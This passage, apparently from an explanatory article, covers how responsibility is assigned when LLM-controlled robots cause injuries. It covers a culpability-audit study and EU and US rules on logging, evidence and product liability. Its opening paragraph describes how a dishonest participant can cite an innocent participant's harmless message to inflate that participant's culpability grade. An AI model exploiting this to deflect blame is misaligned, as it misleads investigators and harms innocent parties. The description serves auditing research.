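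Without stealing anything, a dishonest participant could wait for an innocent participant's harmless message, then send a dangerous command that cites it. In 600 simulated incidents, Du and Chen used tricks like this to raise an innocent participant's grade to 1. Audita never classed that participant as culpable, because the participant had broken no duty, but quoting the grade alone would help the attacker.

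A signature identifies the component that sent a message, which may not be enough to identify the company responsible. The log won't show the engineer who wrote `set_speed` two years before the accident, because that engineer sent no message that day. The technician who switched off the speed limit a month before the accident will also be missing, unless the robot logs changes to its settings.

### Who writes the duties

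Du and Chen kept the causes of their incidents the same and changed only the list of duties. This changed who was found culpable in 69.8% of cases. Most accidents have several causes, and the duties determine which of them count as faults.

Whether the model was at fault in the packing bench accident depends on what the list requires. If the list only requires the model to obey any speed limit in its prompt, and the prompt contained none, the model did nothing wrong. If the list forbids any program from moving the arm faster than 0.25 metres per second near a person, the same twelve lines of code break the rule.

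The manufacturer or the installer will often be the obvious party to write such a list of duties, but both have an interest in the result. Either could add a duty for the human supervisor to read every program before approving it. A supervisor who couldn't keep up with the reading would then be in breach after almost any accident, and the calculation would automatically make the supervisor what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

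Du and Chen say that a verdict must state the duties it is based on. They also propose judging each participant against both its written specification and what a reasonable participant would have done. It would be sensible for all the parties to agree on the list of duties before the robot starts work. After an accident, an investigator could run the audit under several lists and report which findings stay the same.

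Du and Chen describe the result as an input to human and legal judgement, and say that it does not divide legal liability. A court would still have to decide whether the duties were fair, including whether anyone could have read the code in the time available.

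## What European law requires to be recorded

The law requires robots to log some data, whatever their makers, installers and owners agree among themselves. In Europe, three laws matter most to an investigator. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to build certain logs into their machines. The AI Act of 2024 requires other logs, but since July 2026 it has applied to machinery mostly indirectly. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets a court order a manufacturer to hand over the records it has, but doesn't require anyone to record anything.

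At the start of December 2026, none of these provisions yet applied to robots on sale. The new liability directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products follow on 2 August 2028. Robots sold earlier generally stay under the 2006 machinery directive and the 1985 liability directive, which contain no comparable duties to keep or disclose logs.

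### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation covers powered machines with moving parts, including factory robot arms. It excludes motor vehicles, so it would not have applied to the cars in Tempe and Key Largo. It also excludes many household appliances, which may include a robot arm for a home kitchen, and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories.

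The safety requirements are in Annex III, and two of its sections deal with records. Under section 1.1.9, a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the installed software or its configuration. If a technician had switched off the speed limit at the packing bench a month before the robot arm broke the worker's finger, this evidence should show it.

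Section 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must be enabled for five years "after such upload". For an intervention that involves no upload, such as switching off a speed limit, the five years have no obvious starting date. A careful manufacturer would count from the intervention.

The same section also requires some machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and to keep it for one year. This applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

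Both logs in section 1.2.1 exist "exclusively" so that a manufacturer can show a national authority, in response to a reasoned request, that the machine meets Annex III. The regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. The manufacturer must design the machine to keep the logs, but the regulation doesn't specify who looks after them once the robot is in use. A factory could have the only copy on a robot it owns and have no duty under this regulation to preserve it.

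Manufacturers must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a machine reaches the market. An authority can demand any source code in that documentation if it needs the code to check compliance. The authority might then obtain the code for `set_speed` and `move_to`, though perhaps not the versions that ran on the day of an accident.

### Does a generated program count as safety software?

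The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "safety software", but its list of safety components includes "software ensuring safety functions", which presumably means the same thing. It defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

Suppose the robot at the packing bench has a separate controller that slows the arm near people and stops it on contact. Those are protective measures, so the controller's software is safety software, whereas the twelve-line program only fetches a cup. On this reading, the manufacturer must log each new version of the controller's software but can let the robot delete each generated program as soon as it has run.

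The definition of safety software depends on what a function is for. The worker's lawyer could argue that the program qualifies because it set a speed of 0.8 metres per second, which increased the risk to her hand. But gripping and lifting are also dangerous when they go wrong, and if creating a risk were enough, nearly all of a robot's software would be safety software.

The answer changes if the robot has no separate controller and only the generated program checks for a hand. The program then performs a safety function, and every new program is arguably a new version of safety software, though it is unclear whether writing a file at run time counts as an "upload". Getting such a robot approved would be a bigger problem, because the regulation applies stricter approval procedures to machinery that relies on self-evolving machine learning to ensure safety functions. An outside assessor would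 have good reason to reject a safety check that the model might leave out of its next program.

A generated program might also be able to change the controller's limits. If `set_speed(0.8)` raised the maximum speed allowed near people, the design would probably violate Annex III, which doesn't allow the machine or its operators to modify settings in ways that could create a hazard. The same rule may count against a manufacturer whose robot let a technician switch off the speed limit.

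Section 1.1.9 is broader because it covers changes to any installed software. A manufacturer could argue that a generated program is input to the installed software, much as a document is input to a word processor. This argument is fairly persuasive for a program that runs once and isn't kept, but weaker for a function that the model saves in a skill library for later programs to call. Even if every generated program counted as a change, a time and a hash might be enough evidence of it, and an investigator can't recover a robot's commands from a hash.

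### Which robots are self-evolving?

A manufacturer might argue that a language model controlling a robot does not evolve, because its weights normally stay fixed during use. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, notes that most machine-learning models stop changing their parameters once they are in use, but argues that whether the regulation applies depends on what a system can do and not only on when it learns. This is one company's interpretation, and no court has yet applied the provision.

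Robots that save notes and functions for later tasks are the clearest candidates, since their logic changes during use even if the model stays the same. A robot with a frozen program is a much weaker candidate.

It is also unclear which safety systems' decisions a self-evolving robot must record. Taken literally, the rule covers any software-based safety system on such a robot, even a conventional speed limiter that doesn't learn. That would be very useful at the packing bench, because the record could show whether the limiter was on and whether it had detected the worker. But a manufacturer could interpret the rule as covering only safety systems that themselves evolve. A robot with a conventional limiter would then have no one-year record.

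Neither interpretation covers the position that the vision system returned for the mat, unless the safety system used it. Annex III also requires self-evolving robots, where relevant, to communicate to operators what they are about to do and why, but it doesn't require them to save those messages.

### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

Four articles of the AI Act deal with logs and accidents involving high-risk AI systems.

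| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping those logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer, meaning the organization using the system | Keeping logs under its control for at least six months, and reporting serious incidents to the provider |
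| 73 | Provider | Reporting a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died |

Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it doesn't list what a robot's logs must contain. A provider could reasonably conclude that the prompt and the generated program belong in the logs, but the article mentions neither. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

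*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these articles apply and to which robots. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as certain biometric systems, apply from 2 December 2027.

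The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products that only a few provisions of the AI Act cover directly, a change that SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes as a carve-out. None of the four articles in the table now applies directly to a factory robot as machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect both the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

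Article 26 is not on that list, probably because Annex III regulates how manufacturers design machines, while Article 26 regulates the people who use them. But an employer often has the computer that stores the robot's logs, and may have no duty to keep those logs under the planned rules.

The new requirements will also cover only high-risk AI. To be high-risk, the AI must be a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside conformity assessment. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or automation, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The model at the packing bench might qualify under that exception, since one of its programs may have broken a finger. But manufacturers can assess many ordinary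 robot arms themselves, so an arm with a conventional safety controller would probably not be high-risk.

The four articles should still apply directly to many surgical robots, because medical devices stayed on the original list. But a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Whether a hospital's robot has to keep logs could therefore depend on whether replacing its language model counts as a significant change.

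### Software and disclosure in the Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive originally covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, the date still given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive covers products from before that date, so a robot first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December, so that the new directive covers that day too.

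An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A hosted model that a robot needs in order to work would probably count as a "related service", so its provider could be liable along with the robot's manufacturer.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but the directive removes this defence if the defect is due to software or a related service within the manufacturer's control, including updates. A manufacturer that supplies the model with the robot therefore can't escape liability merely because the model wrote the program years after the robot left the factory. It has a much better argument if the employer connected a different model without the manufacturer's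 consent. Whoever made that change may then count as a manufacturer, if the modification was substantial enough.

The directive covers injuries but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. After the jar accident, the technician could claim for the cut hand, but the laboratory couldn't use the directive to claim for its jars.

To get records from a manufacturer, the injured person first has to sue and present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The saved program could help with this even if it doesn't show the cause. For example, if the program lowers an arm at 0.8 metres per second beside a person without checking for hands, that is a reason to ask for the rest of the log. The court then orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require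 the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help if the records are in a proprietary file format.

The worker can use this provision to get evidence only from a party she is suing. If she sues only the robot's manufacturer, she would need national rules on third-party evidence to get the prompt from the model provider or the camera footage from her employer. The manufacturer can ask for disclosure too, so she may have to hand over records that suggest she moved her hand at the last moment.

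### When a court presumes a defect

If a defendant fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant hid anything on purpose. This rule could have helped the plaintiffs considerably in a case like Benavides v. Tesla, where they spent years trying to get a file.

This presumption covers only the existence of the defect. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. The defendant can rebut both presumptions, perhaps best by producing the missing log.

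A manufacturer can disclose only records it has, so if its robot never saved the mat's position, the manufacturer hasn't withheld it. A manufacturer that records very little is therefore less exposed to this presumption than one that records everything and then withholds a file. The directive doesn't specify what happens if a manufacturer deleted a record before anyone sued, so that may depend on national law.

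The directive partly makes up for this with other presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Letting a program or a technician remove a speed limit near people could be such a violation. A missing log probably wouldn't be, because the stated purpose of logging is to prove conformity, not to prevent injury. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, though the manufacturer could reply that the arm did what the program commanded.

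If the case is still too technically difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A worker would have a good argument for this lower standard if the case involved a nondeterministic model that its provider has withdrawn.

### The packing bench injury under all three laws

Suppose a manufacturer sells the packing bench robot in the EU in March 2027, and it breaks the worker's finger on 1 June 2027. The robot has a separate safety controller that runs on software. The table shows which records the law requires.

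| Record | Must it exist? | How long? | Who can demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, generated program and model version | No clear duty | No set period | A court, from a defendant that has it |
| The mat's returned position | No, unless a safety system used it | No set period | A court, from a defendant that has it |
| The safety controller's decisions | Yes, if the robot is self-evolving and the broader interpretation is right | Until 1 June 2028 | A national authority; a court |
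| Versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Yes | Five years after each upload | A national authority; a court |
| Changes to installed software or settings | Yes | Probably five years | A national authority; a court |
| Identity of the software needed for safe operation | Yes | At all times, for the current software | Not limited to authorities |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Until March 2037 | A national authority; a court |
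| Logs and incident reports under the AI Act | No | Not applicable | Nobody |

The word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation probably does not let a manufacturer keep its logs out of a damages case, though this is untested. The Product Liability Directive limits disclosure in several ways, including for trade secrets, but has no exception for logs kept for regulators.

The worker has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If she knew all three immediately, she has until June 2030. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. But the manufacturer may lawfully delete the record of the safety controller's decisions in June 2028, so if she sues in 2029, the most useful mandatory record may be gone. Her lawyer should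 ask for it in writing within weeks, and could also urge the national authority to request it.

Records of the program, the prompt and the mat's position would best distinguish between the competing explanations, but they have the least legal protection. Unless the contract for the robot requires them, whether they exist depends largely on what the manufacturer and employer chose to save.

### Recorders and lost evidence in the United States

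US federal law does not appear to require robots in general to have data recorders. Even for cars, the main federal rule on event data recorders specifies what a recorder must store if the manufacturer installs one, but does not require manufacturers to install them.

American courts rely more on penalties for losing evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and nobody can restore or replace the lost record, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell the jury to presume the record was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. State courts have their own rules.

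Because it requires intent, the American presumption is harder to obtain than the European one for withheld evidence. The American rule does deal expressly with lost records, but it wouldn't help much if a recorder overwrote its log 13 minutes after an accident, before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit.

A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address a different problem, the reliability of machine-generated evidence in court. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the version published for comment in August 2025 would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness. The machine's output would have to meet Rule 702, the reliability test for experts, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet it.

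The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records more than 70 written comments on the proposal and testimony at two hearings. One critic, the American Association for Justice, called the proposal overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee (2026) revised the text but recommended no action for now, and in June the committee above it agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

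The delay probably matters little for a robot's raw log. A saved program or a joint reading isn't an expert opinion, and a party can already ask a court to admit it by showing that the system that produced it works accurately. The rule would matter more if a party asked a chatbot to read the log and offered its conclusion about the cause. An expert who relied on the chatbot would have to show that it was reliable. But Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports that the law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap when the witness isn't an expert. No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A factory supervisor could presumably try the same with a robot's log.
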